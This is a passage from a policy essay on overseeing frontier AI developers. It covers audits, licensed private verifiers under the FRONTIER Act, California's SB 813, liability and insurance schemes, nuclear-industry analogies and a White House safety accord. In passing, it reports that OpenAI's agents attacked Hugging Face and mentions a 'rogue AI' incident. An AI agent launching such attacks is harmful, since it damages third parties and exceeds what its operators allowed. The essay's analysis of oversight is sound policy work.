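California attaches no automatic penalty to a bad audit report, so a developer currently has little reason to corrupt or obey an auditor. If lawmakers made a clean audit a condition of releasing a model, auditors would face almost as much pressure as licensing officials, without an official's salary or legal protections. Legislators should therefore decide who appoints auditors before giving audits more legal force.

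Embedded evaluators can obtain information that a developer would not think to volunteer, but the developer still controls the building, the accounts and, at OpenAI, which employees may talk to them. A law could give evaluators the right to interview any employee in private and require the evaluators to publish a list of the requests that the company refused. The list would show the public what the evaluators could not examine, without revealing trade secrets.

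Developers choose their evaluators under every arrangement now in force in the United States, and even an evaluator who takes no fee depends on being invited back. Having the state assign evaluators would remove that dependence, but it would create a reason to influence the official who makes the assignments. Publishing the assignment criteria and choosing at random among equally qualified auditors would reduce that official's discretion.

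A developer that hosts evaluators voluntarily can also refuse to renew the arrangement, for example after a critical report. Under AB 1405, the state can remove an auditor from the registry, so a developer could try to punish an honest auditor by filing a complaint. A fixed term that only a public body can cut short, with written reasons and a right of appeal, would protect the auditor from both risks.

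## Licensed private verifiers competing under a public standard

If the state assigned auditors to developers, developers could no longer choose lenient ones, but officials would still have to tell good auditors from bad. A regulatory market is meant to solve that problem through competition. The government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private bodies to achieve them. Each company chooses one of these bodies, and officials judge the bodies by their results.

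### How a regulatory market would work

Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, make the main proposal in *Regulatory Markets* (2026). They first applied the idea to AI in 2019, when Clark worked at OpenAI. Both times he worked for a company that such a market would regulate, which is a reason to look closely at how well the market would restrain developers.

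The scheme has five steps:

1. The government sets a required outcome. It can be a number, such as the share of fraudulent transactions that a bank's AI approves, or a principle, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents involving self-driving cars.
2. Private organizations apply for licenses by showing that their methods can achieve the outcome.
3. The law requires every company in the field to buy regulatory services from one of the licensed organizations.
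4. The private regulator writes its own detailed requirements, monitors its clients and penalizes violations. It may also build new tools, such as software that continually samples a bank's transactions.
5. The government audits the private regulators against the required outcome and takes licenses away from those that fall short.

A private regulator therefore does more than an auditor, because it also makes the rules.

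Hadfield and Clark want to avoid two weaknesses of existing approaches. Officials who write technical rules can't keep up with the technology. Industry bodies that write standards have the expertise, but they also decide questions of value, such as how much risk the public should accept in return for efficiency, and voters can't remove them. In a regulatory market, elected governments would decide those questions and private regulators would work out the methods.

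Dividing oversight between government and private regulators should ease Hayek's knowledge problem, because officials would need only to recognize a good result, without knowing in advance which safety tests work best. Private regulators could try different tests and pay the salaries that AI experts command. One regulator could also hold licenses in several countries, which would spare developers from repeating the same inspection.

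The scheme should also make it harder to capture an agency. No official would decide whether a particular model is safe, so developers would gain less by winning officials over. A developer that corrupted its private regulator would lose the benefit once the government withdrew the regulator's license, but the government would have to notice the corruption first.

### How competition can reward leniency

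A private regulator that demands extra work can delay a model, and in the licensing example a 30-day delay cost the developer $300 million. Fees are small by comparison, so developers will care far more about strictness than price. Regulators that want their business therefore have a reason to be lenient.

The threat of losing a license can deter leniency only if officials can tell which regulators are lenient. This is hard with AI because catastrophes are rare, whereas bank fraud happens every day, so officials could compare two bank regulators within months. Suppose a strict AI regulator and a lax one have two clients each. Each of the strict regulator's clients has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and each of the lax one's has a 3 percent chance. The strict regulator would have a 90 percent chance of getting through five years without a catastrophe, and the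 lax one 74 percent, so their records would usually be identical. Officials would have to rely on near misses and repeated tests instead.

Europe has run a similar market for medical devices since the 1990s. National authorities approve private "notified bodies", and the maker of a risky device can choose one in any EU country to certify it. In 2012, reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* posed as a company with a new artificial hip, which they had modeled on one that its manufacturer had recalled for failing too often. They found notified bodies willing to certify it. The test was small, but it directly examined whether a company could seek out a lenient certifier.

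The EU responded to this and other scandals with a stricter law in 2017. Every notified body had to qualify again, and inspectors had to make unannounced visits. When the law took effect in 2021, only about 20 bodies had qualified, compared with roughly 80 a decade earlier. The higher standard had created a shortage of verifiers. Manufacturers struggled to find one with time for them, and in 2023 the EU postponed the deadline for many older devices to 2027 or 2028.

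Frontier AI would start with a shortage of verifiers, since only a few organizations can evaluate the strongest models. If only three of them held licenses, officials would hesitate to revoke one. Accounting has had this problem since Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 and left four large firms. In 2005 federal prosecutors agreed not to put KPMG on trial for selling illegal tax shelters, after the firm admitted wrongdoing and agreed to pay $456 million. Many observers thought the prosecutors acted partly out of fear that a trial would reduce the four firms to three.

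There would also be few clients. An AI verifier with two equal clients that loses one for being strict loses half its revenue, compared with 0.2 percent for an accounting firm with 500 equal clients.

Finally, developers could try to capture the licensing office. The office decides which verification methods are good enough, so influence over it weakens oversight of every developer, not just one verifier's clients. Licensed verifiers would also have reason to lobby the office, because they gain if it turns newcomers away.

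### Paying verifiers to be vigilant

In *Both Eyes Open* (2024), Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han studied how a government should reward private regulators of AI. They used evolutionary game theory, in which players gradually copy the strategies that earn the most. Companies in their model race to develop AI, and safety precautions slow them down. Each company either always takes precautions, never takes them, or takes them only if its regulator is thorough. A regulator can pay for thorough evaluations or save money by running poor ones that miss unsafe behavior.

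Bova and colleagues found that paying private regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch easily fails because companies adapt. Once a regulator is known to be thorough, its clients behave safely, so it earns no bounties. Regulators then stop investing in good evaluations, and companies return to unsafe behavior. The researchers instead recommend "vigilant incentives," under which the government rewards a regulator unless it finds that the regulator missed unsafe behavior it should have detected.

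A simplified version shows what this requires. Let *k* be the extra cost of thorough evaluation, *w* the government's reward, and *d* the probability that the government discovers what a careless regulator missed. If a thorough regulator misses nothing and a careless one always has something to miss, thoroughness pays when

*d* × *w* ≥ *k*

If thorough evaluation costs an extra $3 million and the reward is $10 million, the government has to discover at least 30 percent of the misses for the reward to offset that cost. A $10 million bounty would leave a thorough regulator whose clients all behave $3 million poorer than a careless one.

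The result is theoretical, and it depends on companies knowing how thorough their regulators are. That is plausible for frontier developers, which would work with their verifiers for months. The result also depends on the government discovering problems that verifiers miss, which is harder to achieve. An office that cannot evaluate models itself, or pay someone else to repeat an evaluation, will discover few of these problems before an accident.

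### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal version of this design is H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party. The bill calls licensed private assessors independent verification organizations, or IVOs, and it sorts developers into three tiers with cumulative duties:

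| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Those that, over the past three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year; register with the Department of Commerce |
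| Very large frontier developer | Those that, over the past three years, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Hire an IVO for continuous assessment, with a report at least every six months |

The tiers protect small firms from the most expensive duties. But a company has to exceed both the revenue and the spending thresholds to leave the lowest tier, so a laboratory that sells nothing would stay there however much it spent. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would run the system, could raise the thresholds but not lower them. This rules out one step in Dean Ball's example of an agency gradually expanding into new fields. It also means that lobbying the Under Secretary to change the thresholds could only reduce the number of companies covered.

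The yearly audit covers only a developer's compliance with its own safety framework, while the IVO judges whether the framework and the developer's safeguards are adequate. An auditor needs no license, but neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The FRONTIER Act has no such fee rule for IVOs. It leaves their conflicts of interest to regulations that the Under Secretary would write within 180 days, so developers and verifiers would both have a stake in the wording.

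IVOs would apply a standard that the bill calls "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A developer meets it if its safeguards ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $100 billion and expected catastrophic losses of $60 billion, and a $1 billion safeguard would cut those losses to $10 billion. Read literally, the standard would let the developer skip the safeguard, because the benefits already outweigh the risk. It also rewards developers for optimistic forecasts of benefits, which safety evaluators are poorly placed to dispute. Congress could fix this by requiring any safeguard whose cost is small compared with the risk it removes.

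#### Licensing the verifiers

An organization that wants a license would submit a plan describing its tests, its staff, its subcontractors and how it would keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary would have to find that the plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry. Licensed IVOs would report their sources of funding and check their own staff and leaders for conflicts of interest. These rules are meant to expose verifiers that depend on developers. But developers would still choose their IVOs, and nothing in the bill stops them from switching to more lenient ones.

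To discourage leniency, the Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's license if models it had verified turned out not to meet the standard. An IVO could keep its license by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate solution, but the developer had failed to act. This is close to the vigilant incentive that Bova and colleagues recommend, because the IVO keeps its income unless it missed something. The Under Secretary could also order another assessment to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. Such reassessments resemble the repeated measurements that helped keep auditors honest in Gujarat, but the bill does not require them.

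The threat of revocation has to be the main check on IVOs, because they could rarely be sued. If a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue an IVO only over death or serious physical injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's willful misconduct had caused it. The reason for this protection is that a small nonprofit could not pay for a disaster and might not find an insurer. But an IVO would not be liable for careless work that falls short of willful misconduct. A narrower protection could cap damages for careless mistakes at a level that verifiers could insure.

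The bill also tries to stop developers from softening unfavorable findings. An IVO would send its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The report would have to describe any limits on the IVO's access, and the developer would have to publish a redacted version within 30 days. A developer could still press for changes while the IVO was writing the report.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, would study the market every year. It would count the licensed IVOs, judge whether they could meet demand, look for barriers to new ones and assess their independence from the AI industry. This is the bill's main response to the shortage of verifiers. Because the GAO works for Congress, it could also notice if Commerce were licensing too few organizations or the wrong ones. But it could only make recommendations, which Congress would have to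 act on.

#### From a warning to an order

An IVO could not stop a model. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to notify the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The FRONTIER Act divides this emergency power into two stages:

1. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. The Secretary must normally give the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem first, but can skip this step if the danger is too urgent. The developer can ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the matter within 30 days.
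2. A final order requires a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it on the basis of new findings. The developer can challenge it in the federal district court in Washington.

Congress would receive a copy of every order within three days, and the Secretary would have to publish final orders with any necessary redactions. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. These rules address Londoño's complaint about a "licensing system in disguise". They offer less protection against a Secretary who is too friendly to developers, because the Secretary would not have to explain in writing a decision not to issue an order.

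The July bill had a larger gap between an IVO's recommendation and an emergency order, because developers did not have to carry out the recommendations. A developer had to describe how it would respond to each one, and the IVO had to give its opinion of that response. The developer could face penalties of up to $1 million a day for failing to file a response, but not for filing one that disagreed with the recommendation.

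### What Trahan changed in November

On November 19, Trahan released a revised outline of the bill that addresses several of these weaknesses. It would guarantee evaluators access to developers, have the government assign evaluators, and let officials order corrections before a danger becomes imminent.

Guaranteeing verifiers access limits developers' control over information. The July text already gave IVOs a right to all the records, staff and systems "reasonably necessary" for their work, but a developer could dispute what was necessary. A clearer right would have prevented arguments like the one over which OpenAI employees outside assessors may interview.

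If the government assigned verifiers, developers could no longer search for a lenient one. The system would also be much less of a market, because evaluators would compete for the approval of the officials who assign them rather than for developers' business. This would make those officials more attractive targets for lobbying. With only a few evaluators available, the change is probably still worthwhile, because one office that publishes its decisions is easier to watch than several private negotiations between developers and their verifiers.

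Corrective orders would give an IVO's findings some force, so developers would have a stronger reason to fix problems early. But a developer that could once ignore an evaluator's recommendation would also have a reason to influence the evaluator. Trahan's changes therefore complement each other, since giving evaluators' findings more force would be risky while developers still chose the evaluators.

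The outline also lets states keep laws that are more protective than the federal bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). As of November 29, Trahan had not released the full text, which left open details such as who would pay the assigned evaluators and whether a developer could object to one. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

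### California's voluntary version

California's SB 813, the law that created the state's voluntary credential for private verifiers, uses a milder form of the same idea, because developers do not have to hire a designated verifier. Designated verifiers must report on their funding every year, so outsiders can see whether a verifier depends heavily on one developer.

In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a court can treat an audit by a designated verifier as relevant but not conclusive. Earlier drafts would have given certified developers substantial protection against claims for personal injury and property damage, to encourage them to join a voluntary scheme.

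That protection would have made lenient verifiers more attractive to developers. Suppose a developer expects to pay $400 million in damages, and a certificate would halve that. The certificate is worth $200 million whether the verifier was careful or careless, so the developer has a strong reason to choose the most lenient one. Under the final law, the other side can argue that the verifier ran poor tests or depended on the developer's money. A careful audit should therefore persuade a court more than a careless one, which gives developers some reason to choose a good verifier.

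A disadvantage of the final rule is that a developer expecting a bad result may prefer not to commission an audit, since a critical one could presumably help a plaintiff. The developers most in need of an outside check are the least likely to join a voluntary scheme, and the weaker legal protection gives them less reason to do so.

### The case for the model and its critics

Fathom, a nonprofit that developed the independent verification model and promotes it to lawmakers, argues that even a perfect set of rules would soon be out of date. It believes a single public standard with competing verifiers would let testing methods improve without a new law each time. It values the government's power to revoke licenses because that power makes verifiers accountable for how well their work holds up in practice. Fathom says it takes no money from corporations, including AI developers. It would not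 profit from verification fees, but it has an interest in seeing its idea adopted.

Fathom asked for the July bill to include more ways to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent", and Trahan's corrective orders do this. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, also supports the bill because it licenses verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law.

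The argument for flexibility is strong, because a fixed list of tests would have become outdated even over the past year. The argument for competition is weaker. Competition improves a product when the buyer wants it to be good, but a developer buying verification may want a quick approval. Competition will improve verifiers' methods only if someone who wants to find problems, such as the Under Secretary, decides which verifiers succeed. Having the government assign verifiers to developers would help, as long as officials gave more work to the verifiers that found the most problems.

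Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step forward but argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time of the events. The July text would also delay assessment by giving the largest developers a year to hire an IVO after Commerce licensed the first one with room for a client. If Commerce took six months to write the rules and six more to license an IVO, the duty would begin two years after the law passed, and the first report might arrive six months later. If no applicant qualified, the duty would never begin, so a developer could escape assessment by persuading the licensing office to reject every applicant. A fixed starting date, with government evaluators filling in for missing IVOs, would remove that possibility.

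Records also affect how easily a developer can escape a strict verifier. Suppose an IVO finds a weakness and the developer replaces it. The new IVO will do better if it can start from the old one's tests, logs and unresolved questions. In accounting, a new auditor of a public company must ask the previous one about disagreements with management. The FRONTIER Act requires developers and IVOs to keep their reports and supporting materials for at least five years, and the Under Secretary can ask to see them. But it does not require an IVO that loses a client to explain why, or to give its files to its successor. Adding both duties would make it harder for a developer to hide a bad finding by changing verifiers. A common format for test results would make those files easier for the new IVO to use, and would let several agencies rely on one evaluation.

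In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation makes the related objection that the July bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations of the new system. Members of the public, which would include employees, could confidentially report critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model. But that channel was not designed for an employee who sees a manager mislead an IVO, and the bill did not protect whistleblowers from dismissal. These omissions matter more in this design than in others because officials would get much of their information from a verifier that the developer might deceive.

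Broadband Breakfast reports that the Center for Democracy & Technology has warned about capture and "regulatory moats" in third-party assessment. The center also points out that industry proposals concentrate on catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights. A narrow scope guards against the kind of drift that Ball described, but a very large developer could then pass every assessment while its models discriminated against job applicants.

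### Private verifiers and the four questions

Under the July bill, an unfavorable assessment could embarrass a developer but could not delay its product unless the danger was imminent. The developer therefore had less to gain from corrupting an IVO than from corrupting a licensing official. Corrective orders would narrow that difference, and the developer would have even more to gain from corrupting an IVO if customers or insurers began to require a good report.

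IVOs would have better access to information than most current auditors, and developers that refused access would face daily penalties. The government, but not the public, could see their unredacted reports, and the bill exempts the material from freedom of information requests. Outsiders would therefore depend on the Under Secretary and the GAO to notice a verifier that had become too friendly with its client.

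The July bill and SB 813 would let developers choose their verifiers, while Trahan's revision would have the government assign them. If a common fund also paid the verifiers, as in Gujarat, the main remaining weakness would be the assigning office, whose head would be appointed by the Secretary of Commerce.

Federal officials could overrule a verifier by revoking its license or ignoring its warning. State attorneys general would provide a partial check, since those who opt in would receive the assessment reports and could sue a developer that refused access or failed to file its response. An administration that sided with the developer could still delay them by suing first, because states could not start their own case over the same violations while a federal case was pending.

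## Liability, insurance and industry self-regulation

Licensing, audits and private verification are meant to find dangers before they hurt anyone. Under liability, a developer needs nobody's permission but has to pay if its model causes harm. Many libertarians prefer this because people can experiment freely and whoever runs a bad experiment pays for the harm. The Trump administration prefers it too. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026).

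### Why courts are harder to capture

A developer can cultivate the same few regulators for years, but it cannot know in advance who will judge its case. Federal courts usually assign judges at random, and each jury decides only one case. The victims' lawyers also solve part of Olson's problem. If a million people each lose $1,000, none of them will hire a lawyer, but a law firm that keeps a share of the award has good reason to fund a joint claim worth $1 billion.

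In *The Rise of the Regulatory State* (2003), the economists Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer argued that large American companies in the late nineteenth century could subvert the courts fairly easily, which helps explain why reformers turned to regulators. Today a company is more likely to seek protection from legislators. In 2005, Congress protected gunmakers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their guns. A similar law for AI developers would weaken every future case against them.

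Companies can also shift liability by contract. One major AI provider's terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). Outsiders harmed by the AI can still sue the provider because they never agreed to those terms, but a small business that bought the service may have no recourse. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on extreme AI risks, would void contracts that pass a frontier developer's liability to other businesses.

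Libertarians disagree on how far liability should go. *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, opposed the AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill that would treat AI systems as products. The bill's definition of harm includes emotional distress, so it would reach far beyond catastrophes.

### Harm that no person intended

Existing law may not cover an AI agent that acts on its own. The main federal hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when no person chose the target, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that an agent might do something that a person would be prosecuted for, yet nobody would be responsible under current law. Few precedents establish how careful a developer must be, or how to divide blame between a developer and the business using its model.

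Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, first reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), is meant to close this gap by holding an AI system's conduct to the same standard as a person's. Developers would be strictly liable, meaning they would owe damages even if they had taken reasonable care. States could keep their own liability laws.

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy base their AI Agent Accountability Act on fault instead. A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*.

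A fault standard gives the industry more influence over the outcome than strict liability does, because a judge or jury has to decide what counts as reasonable care. If all the leading developers adopt weak safeguards, each can defend them as normal practice. Courts can reject that defense, as a federal appeals court did in *T.J. Hooper* (1932) when it held a tugboat company liable for lacking working radios, although most tugs had none. But a jury with no better standard may still rely on what the industry does. Under strict liability, the jury does not have to decide how a careful developer would have behaved. However, the developer also pays for harm it could not have prevented, which may lead it to hold back useful products.

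### When the harm exceeds the company's assets

A court can take from a company only what it has. The economist Steven Shavell analyzed the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Let *p* be the chance of a disaster, *H* the harm, and *A* the company's assets. Under strict liability, the company expects to pay

*p* × min(*H*, *A*)

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in assets runs a 1 percent risk of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer can lose at most $20 billion, so it expects to pay only $200 million. That is the same as for the $200 billion disaster in the earlier example, so the larger danger gives it no extra reason to be careful.

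The leading developers are now worth much more than $20 billion. Anthropic and OpenAI have filed for stock market listings at valuations of $1 trillion or more, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. If a disaster wiped out a company of that value, its owners would lose as much as the victims in this example, which should make them far more careful. But most of that value is expected profits, which the disaster would erase, so the victims could collect only a fraction of it. An epidemic could also do much more harm. Ten million deaths, valued at $10 million each, would be a loss of $100 trillion.

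Shavell found that a fault standard can work better than strict liability when a company is judgment-proof, or unable to pay for the full harm. Suppose a $150 million precaution would halve the developer's risk. Under strict liability, the precaution would lower the developer's expected payment from $200 million to $100 million, so the developer would not buy it. Under a fault standard, if a court would accept the precaution as reasonable care, the developer would owe nothing after a disaster, and the precaution would save it the full $200 million. Lawmakers therefore have to choose between strict liability, which is harder to manipulate, and a fault standard, which may better deter a judgment-proof company.

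Victims also have to prove their case. Someone who starts an epidemic with a model's help may have used several models, and might have succeeded without any. If victims have only a one-in-four chance of winning, the developer's expected payment under strict liability falls from $200 million to $50 million. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that the AI LEAD Act would let a court infer a design defect from the kind of incident that such defects ordinarily cause. The Future of Life Institute has drafted another bill that would not require victims of a catastrophe to prove a defect. Both bills would help victims only once they know which model was involved.

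The AI LEAD Act would give plaintiffs another defendant if an AI developer is insolvent. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, a court would dismiss a business that had merely used the AI only if the developer was in the case and solvent. Businesses would therefore have a reason to check a developer's finances before buying, though few could pay for a catastrophe themselves.

### Making developers pay for near misses

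In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposes addressing the judgment-proof problem by collecting money before a catastrophe. Courts would award punitive damages, which exceed the victim's own loss, when a model causes limited harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic. If *U* is the expected harm for which no court could collect, and *q* is the chance of a near miss that ends in a successful lawsuit, the punitive award should be *U* / *q*.

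Suppose a smaller danger carries a 1 percent chance of $200 billion in harm. The developer could pay $20 billion of that, so *U* is 1 percent of the remaining $180 billion, or $1.8 billion. If near misses are 20 times as likely as catastrophes, *q* is 20 percent and the award is *U*/*q*, or $9 billion, which the developer can afford. For the $1 trillion danger, the award would have to be $49 billion. A developer with $20 billion could not pay that, but a 20 percent chance of losing everything after a near miss would still add about $4 billion to its expected costs.

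Weil's scheme depends on a court estimating how close a disaster was. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face did limited damage, and experts' estimates of the chance that a similar attack would have killed people could differ by a factor of 100. The US Supreme Court also said in a 2003 case involving the insurer State Farm that punitive damages more than nine times the victim's loss will rarely be constitutional. If a near miss did $100 million in damage, a $9 billion award would be 90 times the loss. Weil's supporters can point to a 1993 case in which the Supreme Court upheld an award 526 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's conduct could have done far more harm.

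Large awards for near misses would also give developers a reason to hide them. The proposal therefore needs a duty to report incidents, with penalties severe enough to make concealing an incident worse for the developer than admitting it.

### What insurers could add

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance in proportion to the danger. Suppose the developer in the $1 trillion example had to buy $100 billion in coverage. An insurer would charge at least $1 billion to cover a 1 percent risk. If the premium fell in proportion to the risk, halving the risk would save the developer $500 million, compared with $100 million without insurance.

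An insurer has a better reason to be strict than an auditor does, because it loses its own money if it trusts a careless client. Competition among insurers should therefore reward leniency less than competition among auditors does. But Shavell showed that insurance helps only if the insurer can see what precautions a client takes. A developer that paid the same premium whatever it did would have less reason to be careful than one with no insurance. AI insurers would therefore need the kind of access that embedded evaluators are now negotiating.

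In 2026, insurers were moving away from covering AI risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording, introduced forms that exclude harm from generative AI, and insurers are using them to remove AI incidents from general liability policies, according to a press release from Bodaty (2026). Bodaty sells software for controlling AI agents, so it has an interest in alarming businesses. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained coverage of up to $300 million for AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. Some specialist insurers cover AI, but mainly for ordinary losses such as those from a chatbot's errors.

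Insurers lack the data to do much more. Moody's *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026* explains that they are used to technologies that spread slowly while evidence about their safety accumulates. Developers, however, replace frontier models within months. Unlike car crashes, which are mostly independent, AI losses may also occur together, because a flaw in one model could harm thousands of its business customers on the same day. *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, 2022) argues that even in established markets, insurers do less to make clients safer than many people assume.

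An insurance mandate would work as a ban if Congress required coverage that nobody sells. If Congress required only what the market offers, developers would still be unable to pay large damage awards. The official who set the amount would have almost as much power as a licensing agency, and developers would lobby that official much as they would lobby an agency.

### How the nuclear industry insures itself

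Congress faced the same problem with nuclear power. In 1957, private insurers would cover only a small part of the possible damage, and utilities would not build reactors without protection. The Price-Anderson Act limited the companies' liability and guaranteed victims some compensation. It now has two layers:

1. The operator of each large plant buys $500 million in insurance from a pool of private insurers.
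2. If an accident costs more, every reactor owner in the country contributes up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, in yearly installments.

With about 95 nuclear reactors taking part, victims could receive roughly $16 billion, and after the most serious accidents they would not have to prove negligence. If an accident cost $10 billion, the reactor's $500 million insurance policy would be used up, and each reactor's owner would then pay $100 million toward the remaining $9.5 billion. Each company therefore has a financial reason to care about the safety of other companies' reactors.

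Above the limit, the companies owe nothing and Congress decides what to do. Japan's government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima disaster would cost about $190 billion, including dismantling the reactors. The cap benefits the industry, but the benefit may be small. In 2008, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that it was worth about $600,000 a year per reactor, though this figure is uncertain because nobody knows the chance of a huge accident.

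AI developers could copy the second layer even if no insurer would provide the first. If the six companies that signed the White House accord each pledged up to $20 billion toward damages from a catastrophe caused by any one of them, victims could draw on up to $120 billion, and each company would want the other five to be careful. The companies would probably ask for a liability cap in return. A cap below the amount they can already pay would leave victims worse off than under ordinary law.

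### Peers who inspect each other

Nuclear companies also inspect one another's plants through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they founded in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Joseph Rees's study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from the companies' belief that another serious accident anywhere would ruin them all.

INPO sends a team, including experts from other utilities, to each plant about every two years. The team observes the staff at work for about two weeks, discusses its findings with management and rates the plant. INPO keeps the ratings confidential, but its president reveals them to the industry's chief executives at a yearly meeting. An executive whose plant does badly has to face colleagues whose companies may have to pay if it has an accident. The industry's mutual insurer, which covers damage to the plants,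 has also used the ratings in setting premiums.

Rees found that embarrassment alone was not always enough. INPO criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a scathing assessment of its management, other utilities added pressure, and top executives left. INPO could persuade most companies because they knew the commission could close a plant.

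American nuclear plants became much more reliable after 1980, with far fewer emergency shutdowns. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules in those years, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from INPO. INPO's reviews also failed to prevent the corrosion at Davis-Besse.

AI companies share only some of the conditions that helped INPO:

| Condition | Nuclear utilities in the 1980s | Frontier AI companies in 2026 |
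|---|---|---|
| Small membership | Several dozen utilities | Fewer than a dozen leading American companies |
| Shared fate | One accident could turn the public against every plant | Partial, since customers may simply switch to a rival |
| Willingness to share information | High, because most were regional monopolies | Low, because they compete and guard trade secrets |
| Common safety culture | Many managers had served in the nuclear navy | Staff move between companies, but safety practices differ |
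| Insurers with money at stake | A mutual insurer that used the ratings | None on a comparable scale |
| Regulator in reserve | A commission that could close a plant | No federal agency with equivalent powers under statute |

The lack of competition may matter less than Rees's account suggests. When some states opened their electricity markets, many reactors passed to companies that had to compete. Catherine Hausman found in 2014 that safety at these plants did not get worse. But INPO and the commission were well established by then, whereas AI companies would have to build similar institutions while already competing hard with each other.

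### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. The one-page text commits each company to four layers of control:

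- internal monitoring of its models during training and deployment, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks;
- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works;
- assessments by an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- a committee of independent directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the signatories accepted no new legal requirements. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that a company could choose to stop being morally bound, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026).

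Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord provides for no common auditor appointed by the government and no single method of testing. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, as the polluting factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there. The accord does not require the auditor's findings to be published and sets no penalty for ignoring them. The board committee could act on a bad report, but its members are directors of the company that would lose money by delaying a product.

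Evidence from the chemical industry suggests that promises of this kind may achieve little. After the Bhopal disaster of 1984, American chemical companies adopted a safety and environmental code called Responsible Care, which at first had no outside inspections or real penalties. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members reduced their pollution more slowly than other chemical companies. King and Lenox suspected that poor performers joined for the good publicity.

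The accord has fewer members than the chemical code, so outsiders can watch them more easily. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and antitrust law, has punished companies for breaking their published privacy promises and could try to do the same for safety promises. On October 9, the administration's new Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and fix the harm, but did not say what would happen to developers that refused. Unlike INPO, the accord currently has no peer inspections, insurer or commission behind it.

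The accord says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. But companies could cite the accord as proof that no law is needed, much as they have done with voluntary testing.

### When a safety club becomes a cartel

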